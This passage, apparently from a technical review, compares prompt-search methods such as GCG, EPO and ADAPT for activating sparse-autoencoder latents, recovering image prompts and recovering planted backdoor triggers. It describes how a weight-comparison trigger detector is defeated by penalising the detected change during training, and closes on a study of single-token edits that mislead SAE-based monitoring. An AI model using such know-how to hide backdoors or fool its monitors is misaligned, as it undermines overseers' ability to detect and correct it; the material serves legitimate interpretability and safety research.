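Inserting the word works because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared. If no output used two shortcuts, half of the outputs from EPO and half of those from GCG used one. With only 20 stories, the true rate of insertion could be from about 20% to 64%. EPO-Assist may have done better because GPT-4o rewrites its prompts without being told which word is the target, so it was less likely to keep that word where it made no sense.

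Graham and colleagues point out that banning the target word would prevent the most common shortcut, but they did not ban it here. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are harder to ban. The researchers also told GPT-4o the target word and asked it for a suitable sentence. Counting only texts in the fluency window, GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories.

A shortcut can be a useful result. If a prompt about skin conditions activates an SAE latent labelled "hasty decisions", the search has shown that the label is wrong. But finding an unrelated prompt that has the same effect as a planted trigger doesn't help identify the trigger.

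In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings (*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). They gave competitors all the strings and the triggers for 20 of them. Recall measured how much the submitted prompts overlapped with the planted triggers, and a separate score measured how often the prompts made the model produce the target string.

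Competitors did far better on the second score than on recall. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best recall was about 0.17, while randomly sampled text scored 0.14 because it shared some word sequences with the triggers by chance. The searches mostly found prompts other than the triggers that produced the same strings.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that fine-tuning a model on one trigger probably makes similar phrases work as well. Requiring an exact match may therefore be too strict, although this effect wouldn't explain prompts that have nothing in common with the trigger.

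Khilar uses a method that compares the suspicious model's weights with the original model's, without any search, and identifies the token whose processing has changed most unusually. In all 14 ordinary cases, on two small models, that token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising this change during training. Khilar trained eight models this way, and the method failed on all of them while the backdoor still worked perfectly.

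### A test with only 64 possible prompts

A planted trigger is one known solution, but others may work even better. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) removed this uncertainty in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* by training small transformers on sequences of 0s and 1s. Only 64 six-token prompts are possible with these two tokens, so the researchers could score every one and see where each search's result ranked.

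The experiments used two models. The first was trained on sequences like the tosses of a biased coin, where only the share of 1s matters. The second, called the reinforced urn, was trained on sequences where each token's probability depends on the token before it, so the order matters too. The search had to find a prompt that would make the next four tokens follow a target distribution, contain a certain share of 1s, or form balanced brackets, with 0 as "(" and 1 as ")". GCG ran from ten random starts for each target.

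| Goal | GCG's average rank, coin model | GCG's average rank, urn model |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 1.0 for all 8 targets | 4.9 to 16.1 |
| Share of 1s | 1.0 to 4.0 | 2.0 to 17.7 |
| Balanced brackets | 3.0 | 12.3 |

With only 64 possible prompts, a randomly chosen one would have an average rank of 32.5. GCG did much better than that on both models, but on the urn model it often missed the best prompt. For balanced brackets, the best prompt gave a 59% chance of a correct continuation, while GCG's prompts averaged 29%.

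Local optima are a likely reason. On the coin model, if more 1s are better, changing any 0 to a 1 helps, so the search can improve the prompt one token at a time. On the urn model, changing one token affects its relation to both neighbours. If the objective counted how often a prompt switches between 0 and 1, the prompt 010010 would score four, and no single change would raise its score. The best prompts, 010101 and 101010, would score five, but each is three changes away.

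A wrong gradient estimate could also be responsible. The vocabulary had only two tokens, so a shortlist of two would have contained all of it, and Baker and colleagues used a shortlist of one. GCG tested a change only if the gradient favoured it, and stopped when none of the tested changes helped. Testing all six possible changes at the stopping point would show whether the prompt was a true local optimum.

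The main competitor to GCG in these experiments was Posterior Prefix Tuning (PPT), which the same researchers developed. PPT samples sequences from the model once, infers what kinds of sequence the model tends to produce, and then optimises the prompt without running the model again. With six-token prompts on the urn model, PPT usually ranked in the top three for the target distributions.

The result for balanced brackets reversed on 50-token prompts, where GCG's prompts gave a 61% chance of a correct continuation and those from the versions of PPT gave only 1% to 2%. There are about 10<sup>15</sup> possible prompts, so nobody knows how close 61% is to the maximum. GCG's record is therefore mixed even on these tiny models, and its results on short prompts don't predict those on long ones.

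### Recovering the prompt behind an image

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested several searches on a much larger vocabulary in an older comparison, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*. They generated images from 100 prompts that people had written for the image generator Stable Diffusion, then tried to recover the prompts from the images. Running the image generator for every candidate would have been too slow, so the searches maximised a similarity score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.

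GCG was among the best at maximising this score. But its prompts resembled the originals no more than those from a random search, which tries random token swaps and keeps the best. GCG and random search both came close to their final results within the first 25 of 3,000 steps. PEZ improved more slowly, but its final prompts were closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.346 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

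BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, reached 0.397 without any search. PRISM, which has a language model revise its prompts repeatedly, reached 0.440. For a picture of a goblin covered in branches and moss, BLIP-2 described a green troll in a tree with leaves on its head. GCG's prompt included "greener", "trees" and "criticalrole", a web series about the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons.

All of the searches, including random search, found prompts with higher CLIP scores than the original prompts. The original prompts therefore did not maximise the objective, and even a perfect search would have missed them. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor stand-in for the relationship between prompts and images.

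## Four search methods compared on 486 latents

Known-answer tests measure how often a search misses, but their targets are planted triggers, tiny models or images, not the SAE latents researchers usually want to understand. Cardoso and colleagues released the most direct comparison of search methods on SAE latents in February 2026. They ran GCG, BEAST, EPO and their own method, ADAPT, on the same 486 latents and compared the activations without a fluency window. ADAPT did best, although it also tested more prompts than GCG or EPO.

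### The sample

The latents come from six layers of Gemma 2 2B (3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25), with 81 from each. ContextBench took its Gemma latents only from layer 15 upwards, so it did not cover layers 3, 7 or 11.

Graham and colleagues had picked their latents by hand. Cardoso and colleagues instead took the first 1,000 latents of each SAE and computed scores for the same three properties: density, locality and diversity. They got the density from Neuronpedia. The other two scores use the latent's top *N* dataset examples:

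$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}} \qquad\qquad \text{Diversity} = \frac{|\text{lowercase}(T)|}{N}$$

Here *a*<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> is the activation at token *i* of example *j*, and *T* contains the token with the highest activation in each example. An example with activations 0, 12, 4 and 0 has a locality of 12/16, or 0.75, while one with four activations of 3 has a locality of 0.25. If the highest activation falls on "Off" in four of ten examples, on "off" in three and on "away" in three, the diversity is 2/10, because the formula ignores capitalization.

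These scores only roughly approximate human judgement. For example, a latent for questions starting with "Why" might always peak on the question mark. It would then get the lowest possible diversity score, even though a search would have to find a whole question to activate it.

The researchers divided each property into three percentile ranges and sampled latents from all 27 combinations. The paper reports four latents per combination, which would make 108 per layer, but its stated total of 81 corresponds to three per combination. This sampling avoids favoring interesting latents, but it gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the win rates may differ from those for latents drawn at random from an SAE.

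The activation ratios depend on a fairly small scan. For one of the layer 25 latents, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 4.7 million tokens. That latent is active on 0.024% of tokens, so its top examples come from about 1,100 active tokens. The size of the scan doesn't affect which of the four methods does best on a latent.

### How ADAPT works

ADAPT begins with a beam search and then improves the resulting prompts by swapping tokens. With the settings in this benchmark, it runs as follows:

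1. Build ten starting prompts of ten tokens each. The beam search starts from 5,000 sequences, keeps 30 at a time and tries 32 extensions of each, inserting tokens in the middle as well as at the end.
2. Divide the ten prompts into three groups.
3. Choose at random, with equal probability, between gradient-guided and model-suggested swaps.
4. Make 32 candidates from each prompt. A gradient-guided swap uses a token from GCG's shortlist of 512, and a model-suggested swap uses a token that the language model itself predicts.
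5. Measure each candidate's activation and subtract a penalty for poor fluency.
6. Keep the two best candidates in each group, then fill the other four slots with the best of the rest from any group, up to a limit per group.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6, 25 times in all, and return the prompt with the highest activation.

The insertions in step 1 address the "foo foo foo" problem, in which a search that only appends tokens has to keep repeating the word that activates the latent. Suppose the latent reaches 10 on "foo" alone and 15 on "the old foo". A search that only appends is unlikely to find the better prompt, because "the" and "the old" both score 0 and prompts that score 10 would displace them from the beam. ADAPT can insert "old" before "foo", and then "the" before "old", while keeping "foo" at the end.

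Starting from 5,000 sequences also makes it more likely that at least one activates the latent. A latent with a density of 0.024% fires on about one token in 4,200. If the starting sequences activate it about as often as ordinary text does, roughly one of the 5,000 will activate it. GCG's six starting prompts would almost never include one that does, and an inactive latent may provide no gradient to improve them.

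The two kinds of swap draw on different candidate tokens, as GCG and BEAST do. Tokens suggested by the model remain available even when the gradient is zero.

The groups preserve prompts that are weak now but might improve later. For example, the candidates in one group might score between 45 and 50, while the best in the other two score 30 and 12. If ADAPT kept only the ten highest scores, the first group could take every slot, and the search would continue with ten similar prompts. Because each group is guaranteed two slots, the prompt at 12 stays in the search, and a good swap might still take it past 50. EPO has no such guarantee, so its whole population can descend from one prompt.

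The fluency penalty is small at first and grows during the run. At step *i*, the score of a candidate *c* is

$$\text{score}(c) = f(c) - \lambda_i \max(0,\ \text{CE}(c) - \tau), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - t_{\min})}}$$

The penalty is zero while the cross-entropy is below the threshold τ. Above it, the penalty is λ<sub>i</sub> for each extra unit. λ<sub>i</sub> rises along an S-shaped curve with steepness *s*, reaching half its maximum of 3 at step *t*<sub>min</sub>. With *s* = 1, the penalty for a prompt whose cross-entropy is 3 above the threshold is 0.06 units of activation five steps before *t*<sub>min</sub>, 4.5 at *t*<sub>min</sub> and 8.9 five steps after it. The search can therefore pass through gibberish prompts early on. Fluency affects which prompts ADAPT keeps during the search, but not which of those it returns at the end.

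### Win rates

For each pair of methods, the table gives the percentage of latents on which each one reached the higher activation.

| Pair | First method higher | Second method higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT and BEAST | 84.0% | 12.8% |
| ADAPT and EPO | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| ADAPT and GCG | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| GCG and EPO | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| GCG and BEAST | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| BEAST and EPO | 50.2% | 49.8% |

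With 486 latents, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. ADAPT's lead over each of the other methods is far too large to be due to sampling error. GCG's lead over BEAST is modest but probably real, and BEAST and EPO are level.

ADAPT beat BEAST more often than it beat EPO, even though BEAST and EPO did equally well against each other. This makes sense because ADAPT also uses beam search, so it should find many of the prompts that make BEAST successful. ADAPT still lost to GCG on 144 latents, which is a good reason to run GCG as well when studying a particular latent.

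The win rates imply that ADAPT was the best of the four methods on between 33% and 70.4% of latents. It lost to GCG on the other 29.6%, which sets the upper limit. The share would be as low as 33% only if ADAPT never lost to more than one method on the same latent.

### Early and late layers

The ranking of the three older methods changed with depth, which the average over all six layers doesn't show. GCG had the highest average activation ratio of the three in the first layers, while BEAST was slightly ahead in the last ones. ADAPT matched or exceeded all three in every layer, and its results varied less with depth. GCG's overall lead over BEAST therefore depends on how many early layers the sample includes, and BEAST might lead in a sample from only the last layers.

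A possible explanation is that the gradient estimate extrapolates a new token's effect linearly through every layer below the latent. This could be much less accurate at layer 25 than at layer 3, because the signal passes through many more nonlinear steps. BEAST makes no such extrapolation. Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate's accuracy separately, but the layer pattern alone can't rule out other causes. For example, late latents might respond more to natural word sequences, which BEAST is good at producing.

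GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different latents. Cardoso and colleagues classified each search as a success or failure by where its prompt would rank among the top 15 dataset examples. GCG alone succeeded on many latents, particularly in the early layers, and BEAST alone succeeded on others. In the same comparison between GCG and ADAPT, GCG alone succeeded on few latents, while ADAPT alone succeeded on many.

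The paper counts "a rank greater than 5" as a success, but rank 1 is the best and rank 16 is the worst. Taken literally, this would make the poor prompts the successes, and ADAPT's many successes would contradict its win rates. The phrase presumably means a rank near the top, although it is unclear whether rank 5 itself counts. The paper also calls the threshold arbitrary, and a stricter or looser one would change the number of latents in each category.

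ADAPT would usually beat running GCG and BEAST separately and keeping the better prompt, an option that makes sense if the two methods fail on different latents. In the win table, ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of latents and BEAST on 84.0%, so it must have beaten both on at least 54.4%. This is good evidence that combining the two approaches in one search helps, especially since running them separately would take about twice as many tests as ADAPT.

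### Unequal numbers of attempts

The published settings make it possible to estimate how many prompts each method tested per latent:

| Method | Calculation | Prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 steps × 6 prompts × 32 candidates | 9,600 |
| BEAST | 10 tokens × 128 prompts × 32 extensions | up to 40,960 |
| EPO | 50 steps × 6 prompts × 32 candidates | 9,600 |
| ADAPT | 5,000 starts + 10 × 30 × 32 in the beam + 25 × 10 × 32 swaps | about 22,600 |

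The figure for ADAPT assumes that its beam search tests every extension for each of the ten tokens.

GCG and EPO tested the same number of prompts. GCG improved six prompts independently and returned the best. EPO kept six prompts, each for a different balance of activation and fluency, and they often became variations on one text. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect compares the best of six GCG searches with a single EPO search.

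If EPO's result were no better than that of one additional GCG prompt, each of the seven prompts would be equally likely to be the best, and GCG's six would win on 6/7 of the latents, or about 86%. GCG actually won on 63.2%, so EPO's search was better than a typical single GCG search, as expected with six times as many candidates per step. But it wasn't good enough to make up for having only one independent attempt. The number of independent attempts also helps explain why GCG lost to EPO on most latents in ContextBench, where GCG kept one prompt per run instead of eight.

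The same reasoning makes ADAPT's win over GCG less impressive. ADAPT tested about 2.35 times as many prompts, enough for GCG to run 14 independent searches instead of six. If 14 GCG searches competed against six others, the best of the 20 would be among the 14 about 70% of the time. ADAPT's win rate over GCG was 70.4%, so on this measure it did no better than GCG would be expected to do with more searches.

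Counting prompts exaggerates how much extra computing time ADAPT had, however. Many of the prompts in its beam search are shorter than ten tokens, and it calculates gradients for about 125 prompts per run, compared with 300 for GCG. The number of prompts tested also can't fully explain ADAPT's results, since BEAST tested the most and still lost to ADAPT on 84.0% of latents. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. If extra GCG searches improved the activation only slightly while ADAPT improved it a lot, both could win on 70% of latents. Giving every method the same GPU time and comparing the activation ratios would show whether ADAPT does better with equal computing time, and by how much.

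### Settings for the older methods

Cardoso and colleagues also chose the settings for the methods they compared with ADAPT. Researchers usually know their own method best and may spend less time tuning the others. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 algorithms for training language models and concluded that insufficient tuning of the competing methods explained many of the reported speedups. With fair tuning, the speedups over AdamW, a standard algorithm, were much smaller, and they fell to a factor of 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The rankings also changed often during training, so stopping too early could favour the wrong algorithm.

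The EPO runs are the most obvious candidates for a similar effect. Thompson and colleagues used 300 steps and eight prompts, for eight times as many tests as in this benchmark. They restarted the population every 30 steps, so a 50-step run has room for only one restart. However, they observed that much of the progress late in a run came at low cross-entropy, so the shorter runs may have reduced the fluency of EPO's prompts more than their activation.

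The shortlist length might have limited the performance of both EPO and GCG. Thompson and colleagues chose 512 tokens to encourage exploration during a long run. They suspect it is best to start with a short shortlist, which speeds up early progress, and lengthen it later. A fixed shortlist of 512 is therefore questionable for runs of only 50 steps.

EPO's fluency weights, which ranged from 0.1 to 15, may not have suited every layer. At a weight of 15, 2 more units of cross-entropy cancel out 30 more units of activation. That may be reasonable in a late layer where top activations are in the hundreds, but in an early layer where the top example reaches only 20, it would make activation almost irrelevant. Some of EPO's six slots could then hold prompts that barely activate the latent. Thompson and colleagues had warned that targets on different scales need different settings.

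Some of the benchmark's changes to EPO may have helped it. It could insert and delete tokens, as its inventors had suggested, and one in every few swaps came from the model's predictions. Its prompts could also grow to 15 tokens, while those of the other methods had ten. The win rates in the table are therefore for a modified EPO with a small budget and may not apply to the original.

BEAST had a different disadvantage, because all four methods tried to maximise the activation at the last token. If the objective had been the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, as in the main results of ContextBench, BEAST could have added other words after "foo" without lowering its score. It could then have gone from "foo" to "foo the old" to "foo the old foo", which would raise the activation from 10 to 15. ADAPT's insertions would also have been less of an advantage.

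### One small model

All 486 latents come from one model with about two billion parameters and one collection of SAEs. The change from GCG to BEAST in later layers may differ in a model with more layers, or with latents from another training method. Cardoso and colleagues suggest both for future work. SAEs for larger models already exist, since Lieberum and colleagues also trained them for every layer of Gemma 2 9B and some layers of Gemma 2 27B.

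The paper's page template names ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, but that doesn't show that the conference accepted the paper. Cardoso and colleagues posted it on 19 February 2026, months after the conference, and the posting lists no venue.

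## Tests of the gradient estimate, the starting prompt and the fluency penalty

ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the 486 latents. To investigate why GCG did worse, Cardoso and colleagues ran separate experiments on the gradient estimate that supplies its candidate tokens, on the prompt it starts from, and on whether a fluency penalty would improve its results.

### Choosing easy and hard latents

To choose latents for these experiments, they calculated a hardness score from GCG's runs in the benchmark:

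$$H = \left(\frac{1}{S\,T\,a_{\max}}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(a_s^{(t)},\,0\right)\right)^{-1}$$

Here *S* is the number of prompts that GCG improved in parallel (six), *T* is the number of steps (50), and *a*<sub>s</sub><sup>(t)</sup> is the activation of prompt *s* at step *t*. The activation of the top dataset example is *a*<sub>max</sub>. The part in brackets is the average activation ratio over the whole run, and the hardness is 1 divided by that average. If the top dataset example reaches 40 and the prompts average 10, the hardness is 4. (The paper puts the negative activation in the sum, which would make every term 0 for an SAE latent, so this is presumably a slip.)

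The score depends on how quickly GCG raises the activation as well as on the final activation. If all six prompts stay at 0 for 25 steps and then at 40 for the other 25, the hardness is 2, even though GCG matched the top dataset example. The score measures difficulty only for GCG, so a latent that is hard for GCG may be easy for a beam search.

Cardoso and colleagues divided the latents into five groups by hardness and drew two sets of 50. The *balanced* set has ten latents from each group and covers all six layers. The *hardness-weighted* set comes from the last three layers and has 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 latents from the five groups, in order from easiest to hardest. They tested the gradient estimate on the balanced set and ran the other experiments on the hardness-weighted set, so GCG would probably do better on typical latents than it did in those other experiments.

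### How well the gradient ranks tokens

For each latent in the balanced set, the researchers took the saved prompts from the best and the worst of GCG's six searches. At each saved prompt, they tried 128 new single-token swaps and measured the activation after each. For 64 of the swaps, they picked the new token at random from the 1,024 that the gradient estimate ranked highest, twice as many as GCG usually shortlists. For the other 64, they sampled the token from the language model's own predictions. The search never moved to any of the new prompts, so both kinds of swap started from the same texts. If the test covered all 50 steps, it included 640,000 swaps.

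The gradient-chosen swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranks of the shortlist, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. But the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Suppose 16 swaps help, two from each eighth of the shortlist. If the two from the top eighth raise the activation by 5 and 3, and the other 14 raise it by 0.2 each, the top eighth contains 12.5% of the improvements but 74% of the gain.

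A token's rank in the gradient estimate only weakly predicts whether swapping it in will help, but the rare swaps that help a lot are more common near the top. These large gains matter most because GCG keeps only the best candidate from each batch. GCG samples evenly from its shortlist of 512 tokens, so only about 4 of every 32 tests go to the top 64. Testing those 64 more often might be an easy improvement, as long as the rest of the list still gets some tests.

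The even spread also looks like weaker evidence against the gradient because Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even the token ranked 1,024th is in the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, the higher ranks contained more of the improvements. The gradient can therefore separate promising tokens from the rest, but it ranks the promising ones poorly.

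The error was more systematic for swaps sampled from the model's predictions. Many of the helpful tokens ranked near the top, but others, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, formed a second cluster at the very bottom, where GCG would never shortlist them.

The size of this second cluster is hard to interpret because a language model predicts punctuation very often. If 20 of the 64 sampled tokens are punctuation marks and two of them help, the bottom ranks will seem to contain many improvements even though 90% of the swaps there failed. Dividing the number of improvements in each range by the number of swaps tested there would correct for this. But the cluster shows that some useful tokens never reach a gradient shortlist, which is a good reason for ADAPT to use both kinds of swap.

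Wu and colleagues tested the estimate less directly in their work on glitch tokens. When they let their program consider more distant tokens, it generally found fewer glitch tokens in its first 1,000 checks, which is consistent with the estimate getting worse with distance. However, glitch tokens often lie close together, so searching further away could reduce the count even if the estimate stayed equally accurate. With only nearby tokens allowed, the program still worked well when it measured just the top-ranked candidate at each step. The experiment by Cardoso and colleagues is better evidence because it compares each token's rank with the activation it produced.

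Akar optimized free vectors in 150 small steps instead of swapping tokens. Their success is consistent with the gradient itself being accurate and the errors coming from extrapolating it to a distant token. But the vectors may have done better partly because they could reach points that no text can.

### Running the same search again

GCG chooses positions and tokens at random, so two searches from the same prompt can give different results. EPO's 60 runs on one neuron had already varied widely, but each run also started from a different prompt. Cardoso and colleagues separated the effect of the random choices from that of the starting prompt.

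Each of GCG's six searches in the benchmark had started from a different prompt. The prompt with the highest average result was a text that a language model had generated, and the prompt with the lowest was a string of random tokens. The researchers ran GCG three times from each of these two prompts on all 50 hardness-weighted latents, for a total of 300 searches.

The median gap between the best and worst of three searches from the same prompt was 0.20 of the dataset maximum. For a latent whose top dataset example reaches 40, that is a difference of 8 due to chance alone. A difference of 0.1 between two methods on one latent, after a single run of each, is therefore very little evidence that one is better.

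One can also estimate how much extra runs would help. If the results are normally distributed, a typical gap of 0.20 among three runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. The best of three runs would then be about 0.10 above the average run, and the best of ten about 0.18 above it. But the normal distribution is probably a poor fit for a search with local optima. If most runs stop at "if you please" and one in twenty reaches "s'il vous plaît", three runs will usually give similar results that are all far too low.

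For the same reason, a small gap does not always mean the search worked. If none of the three searches activates the latent, the gap is 0 and the search looks perfectly consistent.

### Better starting prompts

The fluent start gave the higher activation in 62% of configurations. Cardoso and colleagues call this advantage consistent, but 62% is a modest lead, and they don't define a configuration. If each of the 50 latents is one configuration, the fluent start gave the higher activation for 31 of them. A split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time if the two starts were equally good.

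The experiment also used only one prompt of each kind, and the researchers chose them because they had performed best and worst before. The fluent prompt may have helped because it was fluent, or because it happened to contain words that activate several of the latents. Testing ten generated texts against ten random strings would help distinguish these explanations.

A starting prompt seems to help much more when it is relevant to the target. For each of 100 instructions, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, generated 100 responses with the chat model Vicuna-7B and used GCG to search for a prompt that would make the same responses likely. They scored each prompt by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original instruction, which is 0 if both lead to the same distribution of responses.

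They compared a cold start from arbitrary tokens with a warm start from an instruction that GPT-4 had guessed from the responses. The warm start led to a better prompt for 90% of the instructions. GCG with a cold start beat GPT-4's unedited guesses only 54% of the time.

For an SAE latent, a warm start could be a top dataset example or, as in ADAPT, the result of a beam search. Dataset examples are a drawback when the search is meant to check an explanation based on the corpus. If every search starts from a sentence about recent celebrities, it may end at another sentence about recent celebrities that activates the latent more strongly, and never reach historical figures. Including some unrelated starts would be safer, even if most of them do worse.

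### Fluency as an aid to the search

GCG usually returns gibberish, which might explain its poor results. There may be many narrow local optima among gibberish strings, and a fluency penalty could steer the search around them. The penalty could then raise the final activation, even though fluency is a second goal that competes with activation.

To test this, Cardoso and colleagues added EPO's cross-entropy penalty to GCG with a single fixed weight, λ. They tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on the hardness-weighted latents. The penalty lowered the activations that GCG reached, and the larger weights lowered them the most.

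At λ = 9, moving from gibberish with a cross-entropy of 12 to ordinary text at 4 reduces the penalty by the equivalent of 72 units of activation, which is most of the activation even for a latent whose top dataset example reaches 100. At λ = 0.3, the same move reduces it by only 2.4 units, so the smaller weights are a fairer test of whether fluency helps the search, but they didn't improve the results either.

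This finding doesn't apply directly to ADAPT, whose penalty is close to zero in the early steps. But Cardoso and colleagues don't compare ADAPT with and without its penalty, so ADAPT's good results aren't evidence that the penalty helps.

Melamed and colleagues also found that a fluency penalty made the prompts from warm-started searches more fluent, but searches without it came closer to the original instruction 70% of the time. Removing about 15,000 uncommon tokens from the vocabulary of 32,000 reduced the number of special characters in the prompts and made no significant difference to how closely they matched the original instruction.

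An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), a fluency weight of 0.003 made the prompts more fluent and also improved the model's accuracy on the task. This weight can't be compared directly with those of Cardoso and colleagues, because each depends on the scale of its objective. The aims also differed. A task prompt has to work on new inputs, and fluency may help by discouraging prompts that work only on the examples used in the search. That benefit doesn't apply when the aim is to activate a latent, because the result is measured on the prompt itself.

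### Fluency as an aid to interpretation

Fluency may be worth having even if it lowers the activation, if it makes the prompts easier for people to understand. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters to judge prompts from GCG, GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT. The 60 latents tested were the 50 hardness-weighted ones and ten that the researchers added because their activation ratios were above 1.

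For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the top dataset examples and one prompt from each method, in random order. They also saw the three most likely next tokens after each prompt, since some latents mainly affect what the model writes next. They rated each prompt on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No visible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise unclear |
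| 3 | A pattern that makes sense only with the explanation or examples |
| 4 | A clear pattern that differs from the examples, such as one in another language |
| 5 | An obvious pattern that matches the examples |

The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.650, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is slightly below 0.667, a common minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

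The fluency penalty of λ = 1 did not significantly change the ratings. For GCG without a penalty, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and most prompts with a ratio above 1 were easy to interpret despite being gibberish. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than those of the other two methods.

Gibberish can be readable in this sense because the important words often remain, so a reader can guess the subject without a grammatical sentence. One prompt that Melamed and colleagues found in place of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", the Hungarian word for "two", among meaningless fragments.

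The penalty could also have brought no improvement because two effects cancelled out. Fluent wording may make a prompt easier to understand, while the lower activation makes it less likely to contain the right pattern. The researchers could test this by comparing prompts for the same latent that have equal activation but different cross-entropy.

### How far to trust the ratings

The correlation of 0.645 could arise because some latents are both easier to activate and easier to recognise than others, even if raising the activation never makes a particular prompt clearer. For example, a latent for the word "little" may be easy to activate strongly and easy to recognise, while a latent for an obscure grammatical pattern may be neither. Rating several prompts for the same latent, at different activations, would avoid this problem.

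The ten added latents may also have strengthened the correlation, because adding cases from one end of a range usually makes a correlation larger. The researchers included them to see whether prompts with high activations are interpretable. With 60 latents, the correlation's 95% interval is also wide, at roughly 0.47 to 0.77.

ADAPT's lead in the ratings has different weaknesses. Most of the latents came from a set with extra cases where GCG had done badly, which favours any method compared with it. The reported significance, *p* < 10<sup>−8</sup>, is also too strong. It comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings and adds up some of the ranks. With 60 pairs, the total can't exceed 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830, but the paper reports 4,459.5, so the test must have counted each latent more than once, perhaps once per rater, as if the ratings were independent.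 ADAPT may well still be ahead, since it also reached higher activations on most latents in the benchmark.

One of the three raters was an author of the paper. The random order made it harder to favour ADAPT, but someone who had worked with these methods for months might still recognise the style of their prompts. The authors also wrote the explanations, because some latents were hard to understand from the examples alone. If an explanation was wrong, a prompt that matched the latent's real meaning could get a low rating.

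The raters knew the answer before they judged the prompts, which makes a pattern easier to see. Someone using a search on an unlabelled latent doesn't have that help. A stricter test would show people only the prompt and ask them to choose the correct explanation from several.

### Fluency as a goal in itself

A safety tester may want fluent prompts even if they are no easier to interpret. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use the model, and that they reveal more general patterns. For a tester who wants to know what ordinary users might trigger, a fluent prompt with an activation of 30 can be more useful than gibberish with an activation of 60.

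Cardoso and colleagues see less need for fluency when the target is a latent. People who search for jailbreak prompts often want fluent text to get past filters that block gibberish, but interpretability research has no such filters. They add that a jailbreak can succeed through several mechanisms inside the model, whereas a latent specifies exactly where the effect should occur. This second argument is weaker, because different texts can activate the same latent through different earlier parts of the model. Thompson and colleagues propose searching for this variety.

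Prompts can be made more fluent with a moderate loss in how strongly they elicit the target. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to search for prompts that make Pythia-12B predict a chosen word, and they rejected any prompt that contained the word. The table gives the target word's lead, which is its logit minus the highest logit of any other token, with the prompt's cross-entropy in brackets. When the lead is positive, the target word is the model's most likely next token.

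| Target word | Most fluent prompt | Best prompt below 6 | Best prompt overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | −1.58 (4.28) | 3.59 (5.83) | 4.62 (9.84) |
| AI | −6.66 (3.82) | 3.09 (5.16) | 4.54 (9.30) |
| grand | −2.25 (3.85) | 4.23 (5.35) | 4.87 (7.30) |

In all three cases, a prompt with a cross-entropy below 6 made the target word the most likely one, and gibberish prompts increased its lead by only 0.6 to 1.5. But the prompt for "dog" with a cross-entropy of 5.83 was "canine not running and shown by 1. >The", which hardly anyone would type, so a cross-entropy below 6 does not show that a prompt could occur in ordinary use.

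A tester could instead search without a penalty, work out which words matter, and write several natural sentences that contain them. For "dog", one attempt might be "The canine was not running, so I called the". The tester could then measure the activation on those sentences to see directly whether ordinary text has the same effect.

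## Single-token changes that switch latents on

The searches described so far tried to maximize a latent's activation, and many stopped far below the highest value it could reach. Activating an inactive latent at all can be much easier. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) often did this by changing one token of an unrelated text. They wanted to know whether someone could mislead a monitoring system that relies on SAE latents.

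### The one-token search

Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and Llama 3 8B with a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* highest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. They took pairs of unrelated texts from four datasets:

- AdvBench: harmful instructions, paired with harmless questions
- AG News: business headlines, paired with sports headlines
- SST2: positive sentences from film reviews, paired with negative ones
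- Art & Science: generated sentences about the arts, paired with ones about technology

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the researchers selected 200 pairs of texts whose most active latents overlapped by less than 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B). They added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each text and read the latents at the last token, where the model's activations should represent what the text is about.

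The five target latents for each pair of texts were highly active on the second text and inactive on the first. The search had to switch each one on by changing a single token of the first text. The target latents for switching off were active on the first text and inactive on the second.

Whether a latent is active is a yes-or-no matter, which gives no gradient. The search therefore used a smooth substitute:

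$$\log \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

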